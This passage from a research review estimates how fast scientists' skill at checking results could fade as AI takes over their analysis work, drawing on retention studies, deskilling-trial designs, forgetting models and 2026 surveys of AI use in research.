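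The case shows how an organisation can lose a skill without noticing. As long as the software worked, nobody had a reason to test whether the accountants could do the work without it.

### Confidence in checking answers

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months. Each survey included four maths problems, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. The study tracked how confident people were that they could prove an answer correct. This is related to the ability to check an AI system's answer, which no study described so far measured over several months.

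The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. On the hardest problem, 48 percent of answers were correct, but participants' belief that their answers were correct was about 35 points higher. Their confidence that they could prove their answers correct was about 14 points lower than that belief, and Hümmer and colleagues report that this confidence had declined on difficult problems.

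The survey never asked participants to find an error without AI, so the fall in confidence doesn't show that they lost verification skill. It could even be an improvement, because on the hardest problem, participants' confidence that they could prove the answer was still about 20 points above the share of correct answers. Pilots and soldiers also misjudged which skills they needed to practise, which is another reason not to use confidence in place of a test.

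The samples are also too small and inconsistent to show a trend. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between surveys. There was no comparison group without AI. The researchers ran no statistical tests, which seems sensible, and describe the work as exploratory. The accuracy figures may not all describe the same people. The figures for the three easier problems, 95.2, 81.0 and 66.7 percent, are all possible with 21 people, but the 47.8 percent for the hardest is possible with 23 and not with 21. Either some people skipped problems or the figures come from different surveys.

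### A trial that could measure deskilling

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define exactly what a trial of deskilling should estimate. They call it the skilling effect. For the decision that a person makes at time t, it is:

λₜ = average of [Yₜ(AI on every earlier decision, but not this one) − Yₜ(never any AI)]

Y is the quality of the outcome, such as whether a doctor finds an adenoma that is there. Both terms describe someone working without AI at time t and differ only in that person's history of AI use. A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive one means that using AI has made people better at working without it.

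Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of using AI, so a trial has to assign people at random to work with it or without it. Suppose that doctors who lose AI after five months then find adenomas in 24 percent of patients, while doctors who never had it find them in 27 percent in the same month. The skilling effect is the difference between the two groups, −3 percentage points. If another group lost AI after two months and was one point behind the doctors who never had it, the loss would be growing by about two thirds of a point per month.

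The Polish study compared doctors with their own earlier performance, so the suspension of screening could have affected its results. In a trial with two groups working in the same month, a change in the patients would affect both equally. The Norwegian trial also compared doctors with their own earlier performance, so its results for trainees mix the effect of AI with that of more than a year of ordinary learning.

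Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to four groups. The first has AI throughout, and the second never has it. People in the third start without AI and receive it at different times, while people in the fourth start with it and lose it at different times. Researchers can use the fourth group to estimate the skilling effect after different lengths of exposure. They can also compare people who have just received AI with those who have had it for months, to see whether people use it better or worse as they get used to it.

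Few trials were designed to measure such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions, and only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. A common design randomly switches the tool on or off for each decision, so everyone soon has some experience of it and no unexposed group remains for comparison.

Even a clearly negative skilling effect would not prove that a skill had decayed, since lapses of attention or missed learning could also produce it. To separate these explanations, researchers could test everyone before the trial starts, which would show whether the AI group got worse or just improved less. When they remove the AI, they could offer a random half of the doctors a reward for finding more adenomas. They could also keep testing without AI for several months to see how fast people recover.

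Such a trial would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 percent, and more if results from the same doctor tend to be similar. At 100 colonoscopies per doctor, that is 34 doctors in each group, but most of the results would come after the doctors had time to relearn. Counting only each doctor's first ten colonoscopies after the AI is removed would require about 340 doctors in each group.

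A cheaper study would show all the doctors the same recorded colonoscopies, with a known number of adenomas, before and after a period with AI. This would remove the differences between patients and let researchers test the first attempt. But doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the recordings would be better at detecting lost skill than lapses of attention.

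## What scientists and graduates retain of mathematics, science and error-finding

Most studies of AI users cover minutes or months, but studies of what people remember from school and university cover up to half a century. These longer studies test knowledge more often than the ability to find errors. But a scientist needs that knowledge to check a result, because someone who can no longer rearrange an equation can't rederive the result.

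### Algebra after fifty years

In 1991 the psychologists Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall published a study of how much high school mathematics people remember. According to an interview with Bahrick, *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (West, 1991), they gave multiple-choice questions on algebra and geometry to 1,726 people, from students to pensioners. They compared people who had taken the courses at different times, rather than following the same people for fifty years. They used questionnaires and student records to allow for other differences between participants.

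People who took college courses in calculus or above lost very little algebra in half a century, even without further practice. People who had done equally well in high school but took no college mathematics fell almost to the level of guessing. Grades and aptitude-test scores had only trivial effects on the rate of decline, according to Bahrick and Hall's abstract, which is reproduced in the blog post *Remembering math forever* (2013).

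*Does High School Algebra Pass a Cost-Benefit Test?*, a post on the blog Bet On It, describes fitted curves in which the scores of people who stopped at calculus fell from about 90 to 75 percent over fifty years. In about ten years, people who never reached calculus lost half their advantage over people who had not taken algebra. That advantage is roughly what the course had taught them, so their knowledge had a half-life of about ten years, compared with the six to ten months that Tatel's data suggest for accuracy on motor skills. A half-life of that length would leave 3 percent of the gain after fifty years, which fits the near-guessing scores. But picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one, so the half-life for doing algebra may be far shorter than for recognising it.

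A reader of *Remembering math forever* objected that people who take advanced mathematics are mostly future scientists and engineers, who need fluent algebra to get that far. Comparing people with equal high school results only partly answers this objection, because someone who likes mathematics may keep thinking about it in ways that a questionnaire misses. About 30 percent of those who had gone beyond calculus reported activities or jobs highly relevant to algebra, compared with about 10 percent of the others, so the curve for the first group depends more on the statistical adjustment for practice.

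Bahrick also told West that people retained material taught in both pre-algebra and algebra better than material taught only in pre-algebra. Differences between people are less likely to explain this finding, because the same people learned both kinds of material, but the repeated material may have been easier.

Further study probably protects earlier material because it keeps using it. A calculus student rearranges equations in nearly every problem, so each calculus course is also months of practice at algebra. The ACT-R equation shows how this could almost abolish the measured loss. Under that equation, steady practice that began a years ago and ended b years ago adds up to 2(√a − √b). For someone who practised algebra for one year and someone who practised it for four, the totals are:

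| Years since practice ended | One year of practice | Four years of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2(√11 − √10) = 0.31 | 2(√14 − √10) = 1.16 |
| 40 | 2(√41 − √40) = 0.16 | 2(√44 − √40) = 0.62 |

Both totals fall by about half over those thirty years. But if a person can answer a question only while their total is above 0.5, the first person can no longer answer after three and a half years, while the second still can after forty years and seems to have forgotten nothing.

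This protection may not extend to what a person learned last. Bahrick and Hall tested algebra and geometry, not calculus. Someone who stopped after a year of calculus had practised algebra for several years but calculus for only one, and might lose calculus as fast as other people lose algebra. A scientist's basic mathematics could similarly outlast a specialised method learned for one project.

### Psychology graduates and doctors

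Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 people who had taken a one-year cognitive psychology course by distance learning at Britain's Open University. They had finished the course between three months and ten and a half years earlier, and few had dealt much with the subject since.

One test asked former students to distinguish names and concepts from the course from invented ones. American Educator's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* (2015), an article by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, reports accuracy of 80 percent at three months and 65 percent at three years, with little further decline. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the former students lost half of their measurable knowledge between three months and three years, but very little over the next seven years.

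Subirana, Bagiati and Sarma (2017), in *On the Forgetting of College Academics*, argue instead that unused academic knowledge fades exponentially, halving about every two years. That rate fits the early loss on Conway and colleagues' test fairly well but greatly overstates the later loss. Starting from 30 points above guessing at three months, it would leave about 12 points at three years, close to the 15 observed, but only about one point at ten years, when people still had most of the 15.

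People forgot names sooner than concepts. Their ability to sort related concepts into groups fell quickly for about two years and then levelled off. Their scores stayed at around 65 percent on a true-or-false test of broad facts and around 75 percent on two-option questions about research methods.

The result for research methods is the most relevant to verification. The questions covered statistics and experimental design, including the name for an experiment that uses different people in each condition. The students had run experiments, and earlier courses had covered some of the same material, so either may have helped. But recognising the name of a design is much easier than noticing that a published study used the wrong one. Nobody took the test less than three months after the course, so the results can't rule out a rapid loss before then.

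Some of the stability might come from who took part, as with the combat engineers. About half the participants were volunteers, and only 44 percent of the former students contacted by post responded.

The participants' confidence fell much further than their scores. After many years they often rated their answers as guesses but still did better than chance. The German students and staff in Hümmer's survey were instead too confident in their answers to a difficult problem. A scientist who has been away from a method could therefore underestimate or overestimate their ability.

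Doctors' knowledge of basic science seems to decline for longer. In *Very long-term retention of basic science knowledge in doctors after graduation*, Custers and ten Cate (2011) tested medical students and doctors in the Netherlands. The students got about 40 percent of the answers right, and doctors with many years of practice got 25 to 30 percent. The students had therefore already forgotten, or had never learned, much of what the test covered.

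Those scores combine knowledge that doctors use with knowledge they don't. When Custers and ten Cate controlled for use, people lost little knowledge in the first one and a half to two years after they last used it. After that, scores fell logarithmically, dropping by the same number of points each time the period since last use doubled. After 25 years or more, scores were between 15 and 20 percent.

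The initial delay is unusual. Albert and colleagues (2024) reviewed how much basic science doctors retain and use, and cite estimates that people keep 67 to 75 percent of it after one year and about half after two. One possible reason for the difference is the starting point. Custers and ten Cate counted from the last time a person used the knowledge, while a study that counts from the final exam starts when students may have just crammed. The length of the delay is also uncertain because the Dutch study had, according to Albert and colleagues, only 149 participants, spread over a very long range of intervals.

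Doctors may not need everything they forget. Albert and colleagues describe "encapsulated knowledge", in which an experienced doctor links a pattern of symptoms directly to a diagnosis without recalling every step of the underlying biology. A physicist may likewise use a familiar result for years without deriving it. This works well for routine cases, but checking an unusual claim can require the steps the expert has stopped using.

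### Why forgetting can slow almost to a stop

Bahrick first described the long plateau in a study of Spanish learned at school. *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984) tested 733 people over a fifty-year period. As Conway and colleagues recount, knowledge fell for about six years, stayed stable until about 35 years, and then fell again. Bahrick called the stable part the permastore. He argued that knowledge must reach a certain depth, through many encounters spread over time, before it resists forgetting.

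Conway and colleagues concluded that the psychology students had retained many specific facts and were not just reconstructing them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed that people keep the general structure of a subject and use it to work out the details. His proposal would explain why the students forgot concepts more slowly than names, but nobody can work out a researcher's name from a theory, and the students still recognised names at better than chance after ten years. Their ability to group related concepts also declined rapidly at first, which counts against Neisser because that task depends on the structure people are supposed to keep.

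A curve can also flatten without either mechanism if some facts fade faster than others, just as averaging fast and slow forgetters flattens a group's curve. Suppose a graduate knows 100 facts, of which 60 have a half-life of one year and 40 have a half-life of fifty years. The graduate will know about 69 after one year, 46 after three, 39 after five and 35 after ten.

Conway and colleagues suggest that the late decline in Bahrick's data may reflect ageing rather than the longer gap between learning and testing. People who took the test more than 35 years after learning Spanish at school were mostly well into middle age or older.

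### MIT seniors retake first-year mechanics

Multiple-choice tests of facts are a poor substitute for solving a problem on paper. Barrantes, Pawl and Pritchard (2012), in *What do Seniors Remember from Freshman Physics?*, tested both. They invited 486 final-year students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to retake the final exam of a first-year course, and 56 came. The course was mechanics, which the students had taken seven semesters earlier, but they weren't told the subject in advance, so they couldn't revise. They received $75, with a chance of a further $100 that depended partly on performance, and had practically unlimited time.

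The researchers sorted them by how much their degree used mechanics. Twenty-six were in subjects that made little use of it, such as biology, management and mathematics. Twenty-one were in a middle group that included electrical engineering, and nine were studying physics, mechanical engineering or aeronautics.

The written problems differed from those the students had solved in 2005, so the researchers had to put the two sets of scores on one scale. They took each student's position in the 2005 class and found the score for the same position among first-year students who had taken the newer questions. For example, if those first-years averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 15, a student who had been one standard deviation above average in 2005 would have a starting score of 85. This assumes that different classes at MIT are about equally able, which seems reasonable.

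| Test | Who took it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written problems | Majors that seldom use mechanics | 61% of the first-year score lost (± 10) |
| Advanced concepts, multiple choice | The same majors | 55% below first-year students (± 13) |
| Advanced concepts, multiple choice | All 56 seniors | 51% below first-year students (± 9) |
| Standard mechanics test, 17 questions | 48 seniors with earlier scores | 52% of the gain from the course lost (± 12) |
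| Standard mechanics test, other 9 questions | 48 seniors with earlier scores | Improved |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and they are too large for the results to show that either written problem-solving or understanding of concepts fades faster than the other. The seniors also had not answered concept questions in 2005, so their results on those questions were compared with other people's.

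On one of these questions, whether a solid cylinder rolls down a ramp faster than a hollow one, 61 percent of first-year students were right but only 11 percent of seniors were. If the question had four or five options, the seniors did worse than they would have by guessing. Many of them may have returned to a plausible wrong answer, as the howitzer crews did when they tested the quadrant. That would be a particular problem in verification, because a checker who is confident in a false belief could reject a sound result.

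How much students later used mechanics made a large difference to their scores on the written problems. None of the 26 students in the group that used mechanics least beat their first-year score, compared with one of the 21 in the middle group and five of the nine in the group that used it most. According to Willingham, physics majors lost none of their ability to solve the problems but did 25 percent worse on the concepts. Nine people are too few for a precise figure, and students who liked mechanics probably chose degrees that used it. But each student was compared with their own first-year score, so being better at physics from the beginning can't explain the result.

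The seniors had forgotten some mechanics even though their average on the standard test rose slightly, from 17.1 out of 26 at the end of the first-year course to 17.6. They had improved on nine questions, mostly about reading graphs of motion, and got worse on the other 17. MIT students in all kinds of degree read graphs and add vectors, so the seniors had kept practising those skills. The researchers picked out the nine questions because the seniors had improved on them, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast with the other 17, but the topics of the nine are related.

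These results give a rough half-life. If the first group lost 61 percent of its written score in three and a half years, and the loss was exponential, then:

half-life = 3.5 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.39) = 2.6 years

One standard error either way gives a half-life of 2.0 to 3.4 years. But this assumes students would have scored zero before the course. Suppose a student would have scored 20 points before the course and scored 80 at the end. Losing 61 percent of the 80 points leaves 31, so the student has kept only 11 of the 60 points gained, and the half-life is about 1.4 years. For the 17 questions on the standard test, the gain can be measured directly because students also took that test before the course. They lost about half of that gain in three and a half years, so the half-life was close to that, though on an easier kind of test.

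A single retest can't show when the loss happened. If the students forgot in the same pattern as the psychology graduates, most of the loss happened early. The 56 participants had a spread of course grades similar to the whole class, which is reassuring, but 430 others did not take part.

Other comparisons of facts with problem-solving have produced conflicting results. In *Long Term Memory for Different Types of Classroom Knowledge*, Semb, Ellis and Araujo (1992) retested 85 students four months after a course in child psychology and 41 of them after 11 months. Students lost more on questions that required recall than on those that tested recognition, comprehension or mental skills, and retention was similar across those three types. But the mental-skill questions were multiple choice and the recall questions were not, so the format may explain the difference. Semb and colleagues also cite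 a Navy course in which trainees had lost more on calculations than on knowledge questions after a month.

### Forgetting one's own code

A scientist who wants to check an old analysis also has to remember how it works. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger and colleagues (2018) asked open-source programmers how familiar they were with files they had worked on, and compared the answers with records of their edits. Forgetting affected familiarity, but a standard forgetting curve only partly described the answers. Repeated edits also affected familiarity, as one would expect if each edit counts as practice.

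Familiarity with a file is different from skill at programming. Someone who has forgotten why a script drops every tenth row can still find out by reading it. The programmers also rated their own familiarity, and the results from the psychology graduates show that such ratings can differ greatly from what people know. The study is therefore better evidence that old code takes time to check than that programmers lose the ability to check it.

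This kind of forgetting still makes results harder to check. If a colleague questions a result two years after publication, the author may have to reconstruct the analysis almost as an outsider would. Clear notes would help, as manuals helped the Army mechanics, but they wouldn't help someone who had forgotten the statistics.

### Reviewers and planted errors

Peer reviewers check other scientists' work, so tests of reviewers come closer to measuring verification skill than exams do. Schroter and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. They sent them papers with planted errors before the training, soon after it and some months later. Trained reviewers found slightly more of the major errors at first, but their advantage had disappeared by the last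 paper.

The trained group's advantage could have disappeared because their skills decayed rapidly or because the untrained group caught up. Each stage used a different paper, so a change in the number of errors found could also mean that one paper's errors were easier to spot. The reviewers were free to keep reviewing for journals in the meantime. The trial shows that a short course had no lasting benefit, but it didn't measure how fast experienced reviewers lose skill when they stop reviewing.

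*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), a closer analysis of the same trial by Schroter and colleagues, found that reviewers missed most of the major errors in all three papers, with or without training. Some may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. Even so, the result suggests that many scientists who regularly check papers detect few errors to begin with. If so, their scores on a test of decay would have little room to fall, and a low score after years of using AI would not by itself show a loss of skill.

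Callaham and McCulloch (2011), in *Longitudinal trends in the performance of scientific peer reviewers*, tracked editors' ratings of the same reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal over many years. Most reviewers' ratings drifted slowly downwards while they were still reviewing, so disuse can't explain the decline. The reviewers may have become busier or put in less effort, or the editors may have come to expect more. The ratings also depend on how useful and courteous a review is, so a reviewer can score well without finding the main error.

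### Practice without feedback

The ratings suggest that doing a task regularly is not enough to maintain skill at it, let alone improve. This might be because reviewers seldom find out what they missed. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 papers a year, 20 of which have a serious flaw, and catches six. The reviewer approves the other 14 along with the 30 sound papers, usually hears nothing more about any of them, and so can't tell them apart. Repetition makes the reviewer faster and more confident at what they already do, including skipping the section where the errors were.

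Some checking provides its own feedback. A physicist who rederives a formula and gets a different answer knows one of the two is wrong. A programmer who tests code on a case with a known answer learns at once whether the output is correct. Reading a paper to see whether it seems convincing gives no such feedback. People who check by redoing part of the work should therefore keep more of their skill than people who check by reading, although none of the studies of reviewers compared the two.

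A study by Semb and colleagues gives some indirect support. It compared people who had taken the child psychology course and then tutored it with the students they tutored. Both groups scored near 90 percent at the end of the semester. Four months later, the tutors scored 79 percent and the students 73. The tutors answered questions and gave feedback on students' work, which is a form of checking, and they knew the right answers. But they had also studied the material for an extra semester and weren't randomly assigned to tutor, so we can't attribute the six-point difference to checking alone.

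None of these studies measured how well working scientists find errors before and after a known period without checking. The reviewers checked papers with no measured break, and the tests given to graduates after a break covered only what they knew. The closest substitute is probably the MIT group that seldom used mechanics, because solving a problem on paper is much like rederiving a result, although an exam doesn't test whether someone notices an error unprompted.

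## An estimate of how fast scientists' verification skills would fade

No study has tested how well scientists find errors before and after a known period of leaving the work to AI. The estimate here is an original extrapolation from studies of other skills. It depends on how fast verification skill fades without practice, how much practice AI takes away, and how many more errors scientists miss as their skill declines. There is some evidence on the rate of fading but very little on the other two.

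### Half-lives for the parts of the skill

Checking a result takes background knowledge, the ability to work through a derivation or analysis, and the habit of noticing and pursuing anomalies. Suppose a paper reports a 104 percent yield for a chemical reaction. A chemist has to know that a yield can't exceed 100 percent, spot the number in a crowded table, and redo the calculation to see whether the arithmetic or the weighing went wrong.

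| Part of the skill | Closest evidence | Fast half-life | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Former students of psychology and algebra | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Working through a derivation or analysis | MIT seniors, and pooled results for physical skills | 6.5 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Noticing and pursuing anomalies | No measured rate | 6.5 months | 18 months | 36 months |

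For background knowledge, Subirana and colleagues proposed a half-life of two years, based on academic knowledge that goes unused. Open University psychology students lost half of their measurable knowledge in a little under three years, and people who took algebra but never reached calculus lost half of theirs in about ten years. Most of those tests asked people to recognise an answer, so a scientist who must recall facts unprompted may lose this knowledge sooner.

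The closest evidence for derivations comes from the MIT seniors who retook first-year mechanics. Estimates of the half-life of their skills ran from about 1.4 to 3.5 years, and the middle and slow values roughly cover that range. The fast value is the pooled half-life for accuracy in *Procedural skill retention and decay*. It comes mostly from beginners doing physical tasks, so it may not apply to algebra at all, but it is still a reasonable pessimistic case for a method a scientist learned once, for a single project.

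The half-lives for anomalies are placeholders. The *BMJ* reviewers lost the benefit of their training within months, but the training was short. The 747 pilots noticed nearly every faulty instrument but often failed to work out what to do about it, so the skill of noticing anomalies may last longer than the skill of pursuing them. Pursuing an anomaly usually means redoing part of the analysis, so its half-lives are copied from the row above. Noticing also depends on attention, which can lapse and recover within a day.

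A check can fail if any one part fails, so the part that fades fastest limits the whole check. That is a reason to use half-lives of 6.5, 18 and 36 months for verification skill overall. If a scientist stopped checking completely and the loss was exponential, these half-lives would leave 28, 63 and 79 percent of the trained skill after a year.

### When practice falls but does not stop

Few scientists will stop completely. A simple model of partial disuse is:

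dS/dt = −kS + p(1 − S)

S is the share of trained skill a person retains, and t is time in months. Each month the person loses a fraction k of the remaining skill, while practice restores a fraction p of the lost skill. With a half-life of 6.5 months, k = ln(2) / 6.5 = 0.107.

Skill settles where the loss and the gain balance, at S = p / (k + p). Suppose that normal practice holds S at 0.95. Then p must be 19 times k, or about 2.03 a month. If AI takes over 90 percent of the practice, p falls to 1.9k and skill settles at:

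S = 1.9 / (1.9 + 1) = 0.66

If AI takes over 99 percent, p falls to 0.19k and skill settles at 0.19 / 1.19 = 0.16.

The half-life cancels out of both answers and determines only how quickly the person reaches the final level. The time constant, 1 / (k + p), is the time it takes to cover 63 percent of the distance to that level. After a 90 percent cut, it is about 3 months with a 6.5-month half-life, 9 months with an 18-month one and 18 months with a 36-month one.

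| Cut in practice | Half-life | Skill after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.5 months | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 18 months | 73% | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 36 months | 81% | 73% | 67% | 66% |
| 99% | 6.5 months | 33% | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| 99% | 18 months | 62% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 99% | 36 months | 76% | 62% | 36% | 16% |

On these numbers, the last 10 percent of practice matters most. Cutting practice by 90 percent lowers skill by 29 points, and cutting what remains by another 90 percent lowers it by a further 50.

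The results depend heavily on the assumption that normal practice holds skill at 0.95, which is a guess. If normal practice holds skill at 0.99, a 90 percent cut in practice lowers it to 0.91, but if the starting level is 0.90, the same cut lowers it to 0.47. The half-life also cancels out only because p was set in proportion to k. If practice instead restores skill at 2.03 a month whatever the half-life, a skill with a half-life of 36 months stays at 0.99 under normal practice and falls to 0.91 after a 90 percent cut. So the half-life affects only the speed of the decline if normal work keeps slow-fading and fast-fading skills at the same level. If it doesn't, slow-fading skills also end up higher.

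In the model, an unused skill fades to nothing, which seems too pessimistic. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar model in which an unused skill drifts towards a default level, though it assumes this for mathematical convenience, not as a claim about how people learn. The psychology graduates kept about half of their measurable knowledge for years, so half is a reasonable default to try. With p reset so that normal practice still gives 95 percent, cutting practice by 90 percent leaves 74 percent of the skill, and cutting it by 99 percent leaves 54 percent. Adding the default changes the estimate modestly for someone who still practises a little, but greatly for someone who hardly practises at all.

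Recovery is a bigger problem for the model. If a person returns to normal practice, half of the missing skill comes back in a twentieth of the half-life, which is ten days for a half-life of 6.5 months and under two months for a half-life of 36 months. This may be about right for an expert who is relearning, but the same equation would have a beginner acquire nearly half of a scientist's skill within two months. If learning half of the skill actually takes three years of normal practice, the equation gives a half-life without practice of 60 years. The equation can't describe both slow learning and quick relearning. The Bjorks' theory separates the two but gives no rates for either.

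### The enrichment paradox

A more ambitious model predicts a collapse. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human capability H and the share of work that people delegate, D, with two linked equations. The one for capability is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is a learning rate, β is a forgetting rate, and ε, set to 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. People learn only from the work they don't delegate, and they learn slowly when they have little skill. In the other equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability exceeds their own and when other people delegate.

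In the equations, people who delegate lose skill, which gives them more reason to delegate. In simulations of 100 people, their average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80 on a scale where 1 is expert level. The people's average was 0.59 when the AI reached 0.85 and 0.16 when the AI reached 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore place a critical threshold near 0.85 and estimate that GPT-4 reached it in March 2023.

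The estimate uses forgetting rates from four studies of other skills, with one measurement from each. The half-lives in the table are derived from the estimate's figures.

| Skill | Measurement | Forgetting rate | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 17% lower scores than students without AI, after four sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy | 21% lower detection after 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 8 months |
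| Navigating without GPS | Correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, over three years | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task, after about 20 years | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

None of these is a good measurement of forgetting. The students were practising maths, so those who used AI may have learned less without losing anything. The colonoscopy result comes from the disputed Polish study. The navigation study found a correlation of −0.68, which Park and colleagues call consistent with a 30 percent loss. But a correlation shows only that heavier users declined more, so the average loss could have been 3 percent or 60 percent.

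For flying, they treat the share of pilots who failed as the share of skill that pilots lost, on the grounds that nearly all of them could once do the task, although nobody had tested these pilots earlier. Even if nearly all of them could, the two shares can be very different. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and pilots once averaged 90, with a standard deviation of 10, so that 98 percent passed. If the average falls to 73 and the spread stays the same, 38 percent will fail, although the average score has dropped by only 19 percent.

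Park and colleagues report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25 and attribute this to real differences between skills. However, that figure compares a loss per session with a loss per month. Among the three rates expressed in calendar time, the fastest is about 43 times the slowest, and much of that gap could come from how the skills were measured. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one rate to one data point can't test the model.

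Their main test uses PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model explains 94.6 percent of the variation in maths scores, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. A separate straight line for each country explains 98.1 percent, but this takes 30 parameters compared with the model's three, so the model does better on a measure that penalises complexity. The larger problem is that each round of PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds. A fall in scores shows that later students knew less than earlier ones did at the same age, not that anyone forgot what they had learned.

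The claim that lost capability is practically irrecoverable also rests partly on an error. By the supplement's estimate, people who start from zero and give up AI entirely need about 2,000 time units to regain half of full capability. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as soon as people have some skill. The longest recovery time elsewhere in the paper is 77.8 units. Experiments on relearning also count against the claim.

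The advice to keep practising still holds despite these objections, but the estimated size of the benefit does not. Park and colleagues write that doing 20 percent of tasks without AI "preserves 92% more capability", but that raises capability only from 0.159 to 0.305, so people still lose most of it. In the simpler practice model, people keep 79 percent of the skill after the same cut in practice. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how people delegate and learn, and nobody has tested either set. Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis that needs longitudinal studies.

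### How much practice scientists are losing

Surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of the cut in practice. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes.

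This estimate assumes that those seven hours used to go on hands-on analysis and that checking an analysis is as good practice as doing one. A scientist who checks for 42 minutes has then cut practice at that work by 90 percent and would settle at 66 percent of the trained skill. One who checks for an hour and 45 minutes has cut it by 75 percent and would settle at 83 percent. The estimate could overstate the loss, because surveyed scientists said they put most of the saved time back into research, which may include other practice. It could also understate the loss, because much checking is probably worse practice than doing the work. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users.

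In an interview with Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026), Codreanu explains that checking means reviewing code or a proof in mathematics and computer science, but testing in a wet lab in the life sciences. A biologist who makes a predicted protein and finds that it doesn't bind has caught an error without redoing the calculations behind the prediction. Such tests maintain laboratory skills but do little to maintain analytical ones.

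The best evidence on how scientists check AI output comes from programming. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from researchers, most of them at US universities. Each researcher described one task they had used AI for in 2025 and how they decided the result was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one method.

| How they judged the AI's code | Share of accounts |
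|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Checked the maths by hand | 1.2% |

Running code shows whether it crashes, but a script that drops the wrong rows can run without an error. If only reading the code counts as practice, and researchers hand over all their programming, practice falls by about 80 percent and, under the model, 79 percent of the skill remains. Checking by hand is closer to rederiving a result, but only six people mentioned it. Even if all six gave accounts that were among the 59 involving mathematical or scientific computing, about nine in ten of those 59 mentioned no hand check, which implies that practice would fall by around 90 percent.

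These figures probably understate how much people check, because respondents wrote only a few sentences about one episode. Shallow checking may not be new. Fewer than three in ten of these researchers regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, in their programming generally. Researchers who never checked mathematics by hand haven't lost that practice to AI, but they have lost the practice they used to get from writing the code.

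O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how people checked and how confident they were in their evaluation. Confidence depended more on their trust in the tool and in their own ability. A researcher who has lost the ability to check an analysis may therefore feel as confident in their checks as before.

Scientists will probably lose the most practice in data analysis. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model, Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6 percent of their time on analysis. Shares of sessions and shares of time are only loosely comparable, but the difference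 suggests that scientists hand over analysis more readily than most of their work.

Early in 2026, most social scientists were far from a 90 percent cut. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 researchers in February and March. Although 81 percent had used AI in their research, only 20 percent regularly used coding agents, which can carry out a whole analysis on their own. The survey recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude, so the true share was probably lower. That was most of a year ago, so the share may have risen since.

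Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The practice model assumes that a scientist has already learned to check an analysis. A doctoral student who delegates from the beginning may never reach that level of skill, in which case the half-life doesn't apply.

Chat logs give only limited evidence of how much scientists practice verification. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. But asking ChatGPT to check its own answer gives a scientist little practice at checking without it, and the logs don't record checks done on paper.

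### From lost skill to missed errors

A scientist who retains 66 percent of a skill won't necessarily catch 66 percent of the errors they once caught. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about how difficult errors are. Suppose the difficulty of errors follows a bell curve, and a scientist catches every error that is easier than their level of skill. Someone who catches 80 percent then stands 0.84 standard deviations above the average difficulty. If skill falls by half a standard deviation, or by a whole one, the shares become:

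- Φ(0.84 − 0.5) = Φ(0.34) = 63 percent
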